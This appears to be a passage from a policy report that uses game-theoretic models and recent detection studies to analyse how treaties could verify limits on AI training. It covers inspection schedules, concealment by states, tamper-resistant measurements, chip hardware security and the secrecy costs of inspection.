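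Inspectors with a fixed number of visits face a further problem when the state can count them, as it can in von Stengel's game. Suppose the inspector has three visits to use in 12 months, and the state wants to violate once and would lose three times as much if caught as it would gain from succeeding. The inspector's best schedule starts with an 18 percent chance of a visit in the first month. If the inspector commits to this schedule, the state complies as long as any visits remain. But the inspector has a 30 percent chance of using its last visit before the final month, after which the state can violate safely.

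Without commitment, the inspector follows the same schedule, but the state sometimes violates while visits remain. If an undetected violation counts as a loss of 1 for the inspector and a detected one as 0.5, commitment reduces the inspector's expected loss from 0.87 to 0.30. This suggests that a treaty with a yearly inspection quota should keep the state from knowing when the quota has run out.

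An inspector's wish to learn can partly replace commitment. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) models a monitor that doesn't know whether opportunities to offend currently exist. For instance, a new accounting loophole might be available, or regulators might already have closed it. The monitor can be certain that opportunities exist only when it catches someone.

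If this monitor inspects only when the immediate benefit justifies the cost, offenders raise their violations until it is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, just as in the simple game. Its data then bring no long-run benefit. Whenever an offender looks safe, the monitor stops inspecting, so it doesn't notice when conditions change. A monitor that also values what it might learn will inspect even when violations are rarer, which forces offenders to commit fewer of them. In the simple game, if each inspection gave the inspector information worth half the inspection's cost, the cheating rate would fall from 6.25 to 3.1 percent.

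Che and colleagues find that this benefit disappears if offenders see the same detection records as the monitor, because they can then work out what the monitor believes at every moment. This is a reason not to publish all of an AI inspectorate's records, although the parties may need to see some of them to trust its findings.

### Paying for monitoring as the time to respond shrinks

In the simple game, the inspector can decide each time whether to look. The two countries in Gan's model pay for monitoring in advance, so they aren't tempted to stop looking once monitoring has deterred cheating. They must decide whether deterrence is worth the price to both of them.

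Each country gets 2.5 if both pause AI development and 1.0 if both race. If only one advances and the other doesn't respond in time, the first gets 3.2 and the second 0.6. These payoffs come from assumptions about the value of survival and of strategic control, the cost of development, and the chance of catastrophe. The assumed chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does, and 40 percent if both do.

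Monitoring finds evidence of a secret advance at an average rate of *m* times a month. The other country has *w* months, the response window, in which a finding is still useful. If a finding arrives in time, it restarts its own program and both get 1.0. This threat is credible because 1.0 is better than the 0.6 it would get by waiting. The chance that no finding arrives in time is e^(−*mw*), so a country has no reason to cheat if

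e^(−*mw*) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0, or *m* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/*w* = 0.383/*w*.

Monitoring at a rate of *m* findings a month costs each country 27*m*. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27 = 0.056 findings a month. Deterrence requires exactly this rate when the response window is 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed for deterrence costs each country more than it gains by cooperating instead of racing.

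The window gets shorter during the pause. In Gan's scenario, the country that is behind starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because about four fifths of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source shrinks as the gap closes. Each country's stock of computing doubles every six months during the pause. A secret program that starts a year into the pause has the same initial capability but more computing, so it catches up in 8.61 months. One that starts after two years needs only 5.74 months. The window falls to the critical value at month 18.9, the last date at which cooperation is supportable, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

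*Timely inspection and deterrence* had already modeled inspections that must detect a violation within a "critical time" to meet an agreement's objectives. Gan adds a reason for this deadline to tighten as the agreement goes on.

The date of 18.9 months depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring were half as expensive, cooperation could last through month 31.8, and if it were twice as expensive, no agreement would be possible. A two-month delay in restarting a paused program would bring the date forward to month 10.9. If the follower had as much computing as the leader, it could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, so the countries could not agree at the baseline price. If the treaty also required both countries to do the same verified safety research, cooperation would become more valuable and could last through month 25.5.

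If a country cheated at the start of the pause despite this level of deterrence, its secret advance would have a 68 percent chance of succeeding. To catch 90 percent of such advances in time, the countries would need 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate they are willing to pay for.

Gan calls the payoffs illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, yet the results depend heavily on them. The model uses a 40 percent risk of catastrophe from a race, but the risk is 80 percent in the scenario behind it. With the scenario's risks, the leader would rather wait than restart during the first six months of the pause, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Cooperation can then be sustained only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, although in the calibrated scenario the leader would still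 reach the most advanced AI first. It assumes that every finding is public and true, which rules out both jamming and false alarms.

### Adding jamming to the model

The following extension is derived here. Suppose that a violator can suppress a share *κ* of the findings that would expose it, and that chance determines which ones. The remaining findings arrive at a rate of (1 − *κ*)*m*, so deterrence requires

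*m* ≥ 0.383 / ((1 − *κ*)*w*).

The most that the countries will pay is still 0.056 findings a month. The agreement therefore survives only if *κ* is no more than 1 − 6.89/*w*:

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed without jamming | Largest share that a violator can suppress before cooperation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 43% |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 33% |
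| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 20% |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 3% |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | none: cooperation has already failed |

Even modest jamming shortens the agreement. If violators could suppress 10 percent of findings, cooperation would end around month 16. Jamming might also get easier over time, because the growth in computing that shortens the window also brings more commercial work that can conceal violations. If monitors lost 2 percent of their remaining findings each month as a result, cooperation would end at about month 12.

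False findings do similar damage. Suppose that, with probability *a*, a false finding ends the pause whether or not anyone is cheating. This doesn't change the balance between cheating and complying, because both pay off only if the pause lasts. But it lowers the value of the agreement, and so the most that the countries will pay, by a share *a*. The condition for cooperation becomes

(1 − *κ*)(1 − *a*)*w* ≥ 6.89.

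At the start of the pause, the agreement could survive 25 percent suppression or a 25 percent chance of a false finding, but not both.

Suppression has been free so far, which is too generous to the violator. If it has to spend an amount *J* on concealment before it starts, cheating pays only if

e^(−(1 − *κ*)*mw*) × 2.2 − *J* > 1.5.

At the start of the pause, an ability to suppress half of all findings would then destroy the agreement only if it cost less than about 0.08, a ninth of the 0.7 by which the payoff from an undetected breakout exceeds that from cooperation. An ability to suppress 80 percent would destroy it at any cost below 0.43. By month 12, the limit for suppressing half has risen to 0.23, so a method of concealment that was too expensive at the start may be worth acquiring later. The parties can respond by making concealment more expensive as well as by paying for more findings.

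These calculations assume that the countries know *κ* when they set the level of monitoring. If they set it just high enough to deter an open program, and a violator could suppress 30 percent of the findings at no cost, the chance of catching the violator in time would be 24 percent instead of 32 percent. A country would then gain by cheating, and neither country would be able to tell from a lack of findings that monitoring was too low.

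### When monitoring leads to hiding and when it stops cheating

In Gan's game, a violator's only reason to accept the risk of exposure is that monitoring is thin. A state that can mask has another option when monitoring increases, which the simple inspection game can include. Suppose that masking costs 0.2 and halves the chance that an inspection detects cheating, from 80 to 40 percent. With the earlier payoffs, open cheating is worth 1 − 3.2*p* and masked cheating is worth 0.8 − 1.6*p*. The state's best choice depends on the inspection rate:

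- Below 12.5 percent, it cheats openly, because masking isn't worth the cost.
- Between 12.5 and 50 percent, it cheats and masks.
- Above 50 percent, it complies.

More monitoring therefore leads violators to conceal their cheating up to a point, beyond which they no longer have a reason to. In the middle range, more inspection can catch a smaller share of violators. Inspecting 12 percent of the time catches 9.6 percent of violators, but inspecting 20 percent of the time catches only 8 percent because violators have started masking.

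The middle range exists only if masking costs less than *G* multiplied by the share of detections it prevents, which is 0.5 in this example. If masking costs more, the state goes straight from open cheating to compliance as inspections increase.

*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) finds a similar threshold in a model where the offender adapts after getting caught. A regulator commits to a detection technology, and a firm it catches can pay to redesign the harmful conduct so that the regulator has to detect it again. Below a certain level of investment, better monitoring can increase the regulator's workload without reducing harm, because the firm keeps redesigning. Above that level, the harm lasts only until the regulator recognizes it. If AI makes redesign cheaper for the firm, the regulator has to invest more to reach the threshold. When human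 reviewers must check every alert and there are too few of them, the rate of false alarms matters as much as the rate of detection.

Penalties can also start a contest between hiding and detection. *Dynamic monitoring of adaptive fraud* (Baha 2022) models an attacker who can buy a new method of hiding and a defender who can buy a new method of detection. Attacks are detectable only if the defender was the last to invest. The contest starts if being undetectable is worth more to the attacker each period than the interest on the price of the hiding method. Heavier penalties make detectable fraud less profitable but don't affect hidden fraud, so they make hiding more attractive.

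In a numerical example based on one of Baha's payoff functions, an attacker who commits an amount of fraud *a*, up to a maximum of 1, earns 2√*a* minus any expected penalty. If the expected penalty is 2 per unit, the best amount of detectable fraud is 0.25, which earns 0.5. Hidden fraud carries no penalty, so the attacker commits the maximum and earns 2, which makes hiding worth 1.5 per period. Doubling the penalty reduces detectable fraud to about 0.06 but raises the value of hiding to 1.75. If the interest on a hiding method is 1.6, the attacker starts buying such methods only after the penalty doubles. Average fraud is then higher than before if the attacker stays hidden more than a fifth of the time.

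Baha finds that frequent monitoring with small fines works better than rare monitoring with large ones, even when the expected penalty is the same. With frequent monitoring, the defender learns sooner whether its methods still work, and the attacker responds by investing less in hiding. Measures that make even hidden fraud less profitable also make the contest less intense. If new detection methods are expensive and new hiding methods are cheap, the defender may do best to keep penalties mild enough that nobody starts hiding, and tolerate more of the fraud it can see.

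A monitor that wants to learn whether it is dealing with a violator may even have to limit the strength of its test. In Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), in *Dynamic Test Design*, an employer tests a worker on probation, and a bad worker can pay to produce the same results as a good one. If he does, the test reveals nothing, so it must be weak enough that he doesn't bother. For a test that looks only for failures, this means that

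(rate of exposure) × (loss from exposure) ≤ cost of imitation.

If a state would lose 10 from being exposed and 1 for each month it looks compliant, a useful test can expose violators at a rate of at most 0.1 a month, so exposure takes at least ten months on average. Doubling the penalty would halve the maximum rate. The employer also weakens the test as probation goes on if it can't commit to a testing plan, but would keep the test constant if it could.

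This limit matters for a treaty when a state can pass the test and continue prohibited training. The employer in Cetemen and Dilmé's model wants only to sort good workers from bad and doesn't value good behavior in itself, whereas a treaty inspector mainly wants states to stop the training. If stopping is the only way to pass, a test strong enough to make every violator imitate a compliant state achieves this.

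### Predictions

A better sensor can cause more cheating if it leaves masked violations as hard to detect as before. Suppose that masking reduces a violator's payoff by 0.55, slightly too much to be worthwhile, and that a new sensor raises the chance of detecting open cheating from 80 to 95 percent. The inspector could now deter open cheating with fewer inspections, but masked cheating would then be worthwhile. In the new equilibrium, every violator masks and the cheating rate doubles. An inspector that had committed to its old rate of inspections would have deterred both kinds of cheating.

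The table shows the effect of changing one parameter of the inspection game at a time. In the baseline, masking costs 0.55 and the other values are the same as before. The entries are this report's own calculations, and the directions of change matter more than the exact numbers. The cheating rate is 12.5 percent in several rows because, once every violator masks, it depends only on the cost of an inspection, the harm from a violation and the chance of detecting a masked violation. The heavier-penalty row doesn't show the backlash that Baha describes, because the inspector here responds to the penalty by inspecting less, while Baha holds monitoring fixed.

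| Change | Monitoring effort (inspection rate) | Concealment | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 31% | None | 6.25% |
| Cheaper cover: commercial growth halves the chance of detecting any violation | Rises to 62.5% | No masking, since cover is free | Rises to 12.5% |
| Cheaper masking: cost falls from 0.55 to 0.2 | Rises to 50% | All violators mask | Rises to 12.5% |
| Better sensor for open cheating only: detection rises from 80% to 95% | Falls to 28% | All violators mask | Rises to 12.5% |
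| Better sensor for both: 95% for open cheating, and 60% instead of 40% for masked | Falls to 26% | None | Falls to 5.3% |
| Higher stakes for the state: gain from cheating doubles | Rises to 72.5% | All violators mask | Rises to 12.5% |
| Higher stakes for the inspector: harm from undetected cheating doubles | Stays at 31% | None | Falls to 3.1% |
| Heavier penalty: loss from getting caught doubles | Falls to 18% | None | Stays at 6.25% |
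| False alarms: 5% of inspections of compliant states | Rises to 33% | None | Rises to 9.1% |
| Commitment to an inspection rate | Just above 31% | None | Falls to zero |

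## Choosing measurements that are hard to corrupt

A better sensor can drive violators to mask their activity, so an inspector needs to know how easily a state could change a reading, as well as how precise the reading is. If states can change every available reading, the inspector must also decide how much to rely on those readings.

### Relying less on a reading that states can change

In the linear treaty model with unknown masking costs and a sanction of 4 per unit, an inspector who cannot commit to a weight in advance puts a weight of 0.61 on the reading. Frankel and Kartik show that an inspector who can commit should announce a lower weight.

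With a weight of 0.61, the inspector makes the best use of its data, so lowering the weight slightly does almost no harm. States respond by masking less, which narrows the gap between good and bad concealers and makes every reading more informative. For small reductions, the benefit is proportional to the reduction and the harm is proportional to its square, so some reduction always helps.

In the treaty model, the inspector's average squared error is

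(1 − *β*)² var(*θ*) + *β*² var(*ε*) + *s*²*β*⁴ var(*g*),

where *β* is the weight, *θ* the amount of prohibited computing, *ε* the measurement error, *s* the sanction and *g* the ease of masking. The table uses the same variances as before (4, 1 and 0.25). Its third row assumes a correlation of one half between program size and ease of masking, which adds a term to the formula. The last row is Frankel and Kartik's own example, which has no measurement error.

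| | Weight without commitment | Best committed weight | Weight that looks best afterwards | Fall in average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanction of 2 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 2% |
| Sanction of 4 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 4% |
| Sanction of 2, larger programs easier to mask | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 5% |
| Frankel and Kartik's example | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 9% |

These gains are modest, and the inspector gets them only if it keeps its promise. Once states have masked less, the readings are more reliable than their weight in the rule reflects, so the inspector is tempted to raise that weight again. States that expect this will mask more from the start. Frankel and Kartik prove that commitment can be worth far more in some cases where, in treaty terms, the largest programs are almost always the easiest to mask.

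If the inspector knows what masking costs the state, it can add back the right amount and has no reason to underweight the reading. Deterrence is a more serious problem because, in this model, one more unit of prohibited training raises the expected sanction by *sβ*, and masking one unit lowers it by the same amount. Cutting the weight *β* from 0.61 to 0.54 reduces both effects from 2.46 to 2.17. A larger sanction would restore the deterrent, but it would also restore the motive to mask. Underweighting therefore helps an inspector estimate the size of a program, but deterring one requires a reading that responds to training and that the state can't easily distort.

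### Tests that allow for falsification

*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies a similar problem for yes-or-no decisions. One of its examples is car emissions, where manufacturers have fitted devices that make a car run cleaner during an official test than on the road. In the model, a regulator commits to a test, and the manufacturer can secretly falsify what goes into it, at a cost that rises with the size of the falsification.

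Suppose a treaty allows 10 units of training, states do between 0 and 20 units, clearance is worth 10 to a state, and masking costs 2 per unit. No state will then mask more than 5 units. If the inspector clears every reading up to 10, a state doing 15 units can pass by masking 5. If the inspector instead clears only readings up to 5, every compliant state passes and no violator does, because a state at the legal limit is just willing to mask 5 units, while a state above the limit would have to spend more than clearance is worth.

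The drawback is that compliant states doing between 5 and 10 units have to mask to pass. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification" and prove that the best test must rely on it. A real treaty would probably forbid masking by anyone. A strict working limit would still protect the inspector, but those states would have to train less than the treaty nominally allows.

A stricter limit isn't enough when masking lowers a state's payoff by only 0.5 per unit. Even a state doing 20 units could mask all of them without losing more than clearance is worth, and the inspector can't demand a reading below 0. The best test then clears a reading of 0 for certain, and clears higher readings with a probability that falls by 5 percentage points per unit. A violator doing 12 units has a 40 percent chance of clearance without masking. Masking would make clearance certain but lower the violator's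 payoff by 6, which is what the additional 60 percentage points are worth. The inspector lets some violators through so that the rest have no reason to imitate compliant states.

If a state loses nothing by masking, such a test is useless unless the inspector can detect the masking itself. An inspector that can see how much a state has falsified can discount the result accordingly, and the prospect of that discount discourages masking. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that the ability to detect falsification matters most when a state loses little by falsifying.

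In their model, only the test has to be fixed in advance. The governments that receive the result can respond as they wish, because following the test's recommendation is in their interest. An independent technical body could therefore run the agreed test and report only whether a state passed. This is easier to arrange than Frankel and Kartik's solution, in which the inspector sees the data but must not use it fully.

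### Secret rules and random checks

Inspectors might instead keep their decision rule secret, so that states don't know what to falsify. Suppose an inspector has two tests, each of which always catches a violator that hasn't prepared for it. Preparing for a test reduces the state's payoff by 3. The state gains 5 from an undetected violation and loses 5 if caught. If the inspector announces which test it will use, the state prepares for that one and gains 2 overall. If the inspector tosses a coin to choose the test after the state has acted, the state has to prepare for both to be sure of escaping detection. That reduces its payoff by 6, which is more than the 5 it gains from the violation.

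A fixed but secret choice of test would work just as well until a spy or a pattern in past accusations revealed it. The coin toss is safer because there is nothing to leak before the toss, even if the inspector publishes the procedure. Frankel and Kartik cite related findings, including work by Ederer, Holden and Meyer on how randomized rewards can reduce gaming.

Underweighting reduces masking only if states know about it, because they mask according to the weight they expect the inspector to use. If they expect 0.61 and the inspector secretly uses 0.54, they mask as much as before and the inspector makes worse use of the readings. An inspector should therefore publish how much it relies on each kind of evidence and keep secret only which sites, days or jobs it will check.

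A secret rule is also harder to test and to defend. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, released their program for recognizing AI training so that other researchers could try to defeat it. It recognized 95.2 percent of training disguised in ways that were new to it. The average fell to 92.2 percent when they included disguises designed with knowledge of the program. Secrecy therefore helped somewhat, but an inspector that never let outsiders attack its methods wouldn't know the weaknesses of those methods.

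### Adding a second reading

Another way to make evidence harder to corrupt is to measure something else as well. Suppose a violation raises each reading by one standard deviation of its error (*v*/*σ* = 1) and the false-alarm probability is 5 percent. A single reading then has a hit probability of 26 percent. Averaging two equally good readings, whose errors have correlation *r*, raises the strength of the evidence to

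(*v*/*σ*) × √(2/(1 + *r*)).

| Evidence | Strength | Hit probability |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 1.00 | 26% |
| Two readings, independent errors | 1.41 | 41% |
| Two readings, errors correlated at 0.5 | 1.15 | 31% |
| Two readings, same error | 1.00 | 26% |

The last case is easy to create by accident. An inspector might measure a data center's computing once from its electricity use and once from its cloud bills, subtracting the same estimate of customer demand each time. If nearly all the uncertainty is in that estimate, the second measurement adds almost no information.

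Shared error can be useful, however, if the violation affects only one of the readings. Traffic between a data center and its customers might reflect the same swings in demand as total computing but not be affected by hidden training. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9, the inspector could use the traffic to remove most of the uncertainty about commercial use, and the hit probability would rise from 26 to 74 percent. This works only if the state can't easily fake traffic.

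A second reading can also make detection less likely. If the state can mask the whole violation in one of two independent readings and the inspector still averages them, the hit probability drops to 17 percent, lower than with the reliable reading alone. Frankel and Kartik describe work in which Ball extends their model to several measurements and finds that, under certain conditions, a committed decision maker should rely less on all of them. When one reading is much harder to change than the other, the treaty example suggests relying mainly on the harder one and treating a large disagreement between the two as a sign of masking.

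### How independent are the six layers?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker and colleagues, proposes combining six kinds of evidence, which it calls layers. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, and external sensors such as power meters. The other three depend on people and come from whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The paper describes the layers as largely independent.

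Extra layers help much less when their errors are correlated. If each layer gave a reading with *v*/*σ* equal to 1, six independent readings would have a hit probability of 79 percent. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, that probability would be only 37 percent, less than for two independent readings.

The layers use different equipment, but some of them could fail together. A state that limits a program to a handful of loyal people weakens both whistleblowing and interviews, and probably foreign spying too. A data center that inspectors don't know about escapes all three technical layers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which proposes recording everything that enters and leaves a group of AI chips, explicitly excludes undeclared computing. A modeler should therefore estimate how correlated the layers' failures are for each type of violation instead of assuming one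 figure for the whole system.

### Can instruments tell training from customer work?

Until recently, there was little evidence on how well the technical layers would work against a state that tried to defeat them. In their catalogue *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart expected that recognizing training from power use would probably be difficult against such a state. Four papers from 2026 have since tested the idea.

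Rahman and Tajdari used counters built into GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. The counters report quantities such as temperature, power and memory use once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models and improved their detector over five rounds, inventing new disguises in each. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single GPU. The inspector would own the probe, so the operator could not tamper with the measurement, though it could still change the work on the chip.

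In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for training in simulated readings from a power meter serving a whole data center. Training tends to alternate between heavy calculation and communication about once a second, and their method follows this rhythm as it drifts. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead learned only what the declared work looks like and treated anything else on the chip as suspicious, so the inspector doesn't have to anticipate each disguise.

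| Test | No attempt to hide | Attempts to hide | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false positives | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest cases | Assumes the operator can't alter the counters |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | At least 99% detection for three disguises; 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with a rule aimed at it | One GPU |
| Kimpson, Baker and Graham | At least 96% detection in five minutes, 1% false alarms | At least 87% of runs caught within a day, 0.1% false alarms | Simulated data |
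| Kimpson | At least 99.9% of training periods flagged | The same for five kinds of disguise; all 188 hidden episodes caught | One GPU; operator doesn't adapt to the detector |

All four studies included an operator who tries to hide, but only Rahman and Tajdari let the disguises and the detector evolve together over several rounds. Gargiulo and Kulp designed the extra rule for their hardest disguise after seeing the problem, so its success is weak evidence that it would work against a new disguise. No one has published a comparable test in a working data center with thousands of chips.

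An accurate detector can also produce many false alarms. If one job in 1,000 were prohibited training, only about 3 percent of the jobs flagged by a detector with Rahman and Tajdari's error rates would be prohibited. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to combine evidence from many chips, which should be possible for a large training run because it uses thousands of them at once.

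The most encouraging results show that hiding a training run can slow it down or require more computing. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of hiding from the power meter, and only one defeated their method in many of the five-minute periods. In small-scale experiments, that one required 93 to 267 percent more computing to train an equally good model. The extra computing makes the violation easier to find in the accounts of total computing. If the original run had a 26 percent chance of being detected there, the enlarged run would have a chance of between 61 and 98 percent, provided the state couldn't pass off the additional computing as customer work. This effect is a better reason to combine the two measurements than the precision of either one.

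Regular workloads other than training can set off Kimpson and colleagues' meter. Their method also depends on honest recordings of the declared work. Incomplete recordings may cause constant alarms, which at least reveal the problem, but if the operator corrupts the recordings, the monitor may miss training without any sign that something is wrong. Testing the monitor on known training exposes only some of these failures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that training and customer use may become harder to tell apart as their methods converge, so a detector that works now may stop working.

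### Hardware that reports its own use

Chips could also record their own activity. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips with protected meters that sign each reading with a secret cryptographic key. The signature proves which chip the reading came from and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the meter was accurate, so the risk of corruption moves from the data center's operator to whoever designed, made or tampered with the chip.

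Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect existing commercial security designs to fall short because their makers planned for weaker attackers and were in a hurry to sell chips. They suggest, among other measures, passing everything through two security processors, one from each rival bloc, and shutting the device down if the two disagree. Each bloc could then trust the device without trusting the other's processor, although both would still need to trust the case around the processors.

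They also suggest examining a random sample of finished devices in detail, perhaps one in 1,000. If the examination never missed a compromised device, sampling at that rate would have a 63 percent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, and would almost certainly detect the tens of thousands needed for a large training run. If only one device were compromised, the chance of finding it would be 0.1 percent, and Aarne and Petrie say one might be enough to steal a powerful model. Sampling is therefore much better suited to enforcing a limit on training than to protecting secrets.

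### Separating training chips from other computing

An inspector may also be able to get a less noisy reading if less commercial computing shares the building. In the earlier example, the inspector had a 13 percent chance of detecting a prohibited run among 40 units of commercial computing and a 99 percent chance among 5 units. A treaty could require companies to put chips capable of large training runs in separate data centers and run most customer work elsewhere.

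The inspector would then have to check that the other data centers can't train large models. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links inside the group but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link would carry a model's answers to customers but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange when they train together. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart based their proposed limits on theoretical calculations, which *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* aims to test in experiments with AI chips.

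This measurement is hard to corrupt because the state would have to add a physical connection or find a way to train with less communication. The second is more worrying because researchers are already improving such methods for commercial reasons. An agreement would need to revise its limits as the methods improve.

The table compares these proposals with the others in the two catalogues:

| Proposal | What it measures | Who could influence the reading | Tests and readiness |
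|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections that count chips | Number and location of chips | Smugglers, or a state that hides chips | Could start at once if states grant access |
| Security features in chips | The chip's own record of its work | Designers, manufacturers, anyone who breaks the security | Related features are in commercial use, but not secure enough for rival states |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Operators who disguise traffic; makers of the taps | Suitable taps and methods of analysis still need development |
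| Power and current sensors | Electrical activity | Operators who reshape the work | Tests on single GPUs and simulated data centers |
| Limits on connections | Whether groups of chips could train together | Operators who add links or need less communication | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
| Re-running declared jobs | Whether declared work is real | Operators who invent plausible jobs | Needs a computing center that both sides trust |
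| Whistleblowers and interviews | What employees know | States that select, reward or threaten employees | Precedents exist; effectiveness against a determined state is unclear |
| National intelligence | Signs of secret programs | States that practice secrecy and deception | Already in use, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

Counting chips and limiting connections look the hardest to corrupt, because both concern physical objects. Neither shows what a chip is computing, so an inspector would still need to use power sensors or re-run jobs at data centers that are allowed to train models.

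### What monitoring reveals besides violations

Vaynman and Volpe warned that close inspections can reveal secrets unrelated to a treaty. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. Monitoring must deter cheating without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than is safe, no agreement is possible. Without this conflict, the states could always agree, however tempting it was to cheat, because the state that might arm could open itself to inspection.

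A small example, constructed for this report, shows how the range of workable agreements can disappear. Suppose deterrence requires at least a 25 percent chance of detecting a violation, as in the inspection game. Monitoring with a detection chance of *d* exposes secrets worth 10*d* to the monitoring state, which will break the agreement if they are worth more than 3. Any detection chance between 25 and 30 percent then works. If the data centers also do military work and the same monitoring exposes twice as much, the safe maximum drops to 15 percent, which is too low to deter violations, so no agreement works. Masking can have the same effect. If it halves the chance of detection in the original case, the inspector needs monitoring that would catch 50 percent of open violations, which exposes secrets worth 5, above the limit of 3.

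More spending on monitoring would ease the budget limit in Gan's model, but it doesn't solve this problem. Separating training from other work might solve it, because inspectors of the training centers would see fewer unrelated secrets.

Coe and Vaynman give the example of Iraq, which had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. It continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, so inspectors could never reassure the outside world. Obstruction was weak evidence of cheating, as with the trade secrets in the earlier example.

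Agreements that succeeded also support the theory. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which they could count through espionage, but not land or air forces, which would have required inspections. However, Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out false alarms and treats the cost of monitoring as negligible. Both simplifications make agreement look easier than it would be for AI, where lawful work can resemble a violation.

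In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that solving one of these problems for AI can worsen another. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and increases the fear of espionage. Better AI analysis speeds up this cycle because it can find both violations and secrets in data that once seemed harmless. The inspected state must also consider what future systems might learn from data the inspector has stored.

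Daley doesn't model this cycle, but the example above shows when the argument holds. Suppose better analysis lets the inspector achieve the same chance of detection with half the access. If each unit of access exposes no more secrets than before, the safe maximum rises from 30 to 60 percent. If each unit exposes three times as many, the maximum falls to 20 percent and the agreement fails. The result depends on the value of the secrets exposed per percentage point of detection, which a technical improvement can raise or lower.

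Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that inspectors should collect evidence in a form that separates compliance from everything else, and that the inspected state should be able to check that they have. The recent tests suggest starting with the sampling rate. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the current ten million times a second, and they cite attacks that used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of neural networks. Yet their detector lost little accuracy when they cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256, and Kimpson and colleagues' simulated power meter needs only two readings a second. A treaty could therefore specify a slow meter, so that the inspected state wouldn't have to trust inspectors to ignore what a fast one picks up. Negotiators would need to know what such instruments leak as well as what they detect, and the tests measured only detection.

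## Checking the models' predictions against evidence

No AI treaty has inspectors yet, so evidence about how people respond to monitoring has to come from laboratory games, other kinds of regulation and older treaties. Such evidence can test three of the models' predictions: parties will manipulate readings more when they gain more by it, observers will expect the manipulation and correct for it, and when the response depends on a threshold, readings will cluster just on the safe side of it.

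### Signal jamming in the laboratory

In *Career concerns incentives*, Koch, Morgenstern and Raab (2009) turned Holmström's model of workers and employers into a game for 84 students. The students played 12 rounds in groups of seven, with three as managers and four as firms. A computer gave each manager an ability between 0 and 19, which nobody could see. The manager then bought effort at a rising cost, and the firms bid for the manager after seeing only the sum of ability and effort. A firm that hired a manager earned the manager's ability minus the wage, so effort made the manager look more able but was worth nothing to the firm.

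Half the groups played a version in which firms saw ability and effort separately. Effort can't fool anyone in that version, so the model predicts that managers will buy none. Managers bought an average of 6.96 units when ability was hidden and 4.17 when it was visible. The difference is statistically significant and in the predicted direction, but managers who had nothing to gain still bought more than half as much effort as the others. The paper attributes this mainly to mistakes, which managers took a long time to correct because the mistakes rarely led to an overall loss. Comparing the two versions tests the model better than the hidden-ability average alone does, because the model allows any effort from 0 to 12 when ability is hidden.

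An earlier experiment by Irlenbusch and Sliwka had the opposite result, with average effort of 3.56 when ability was hidden and 5.50 when it was visible. In their game, effort also earned money for the firm, and firms could make a generous offer before the manager chose how hard to work. Koch, Morgenstern and Raab think managers were repaying good wages, which is easier when the firm can see the effort. Openness might similarly encourage good behavior in a treaty whose parties value each other's goodwill, for reasons that signal-jamming models leave out.

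Andrew Kloosterman's *Signal Jamming in Repeated Games* tests the market-entry model in three versions that differ in how much future profits count. Established firms jammed more when future profits counted more, as the theory predicts. Entrants also stayed out by mistake when there had been no jamming, so the established firm benefited without having to jam. An inspector who expects every reading to be spoiled could make the same mistake by dismissing evidence that nobody has tampered with.

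### Air pollution in China

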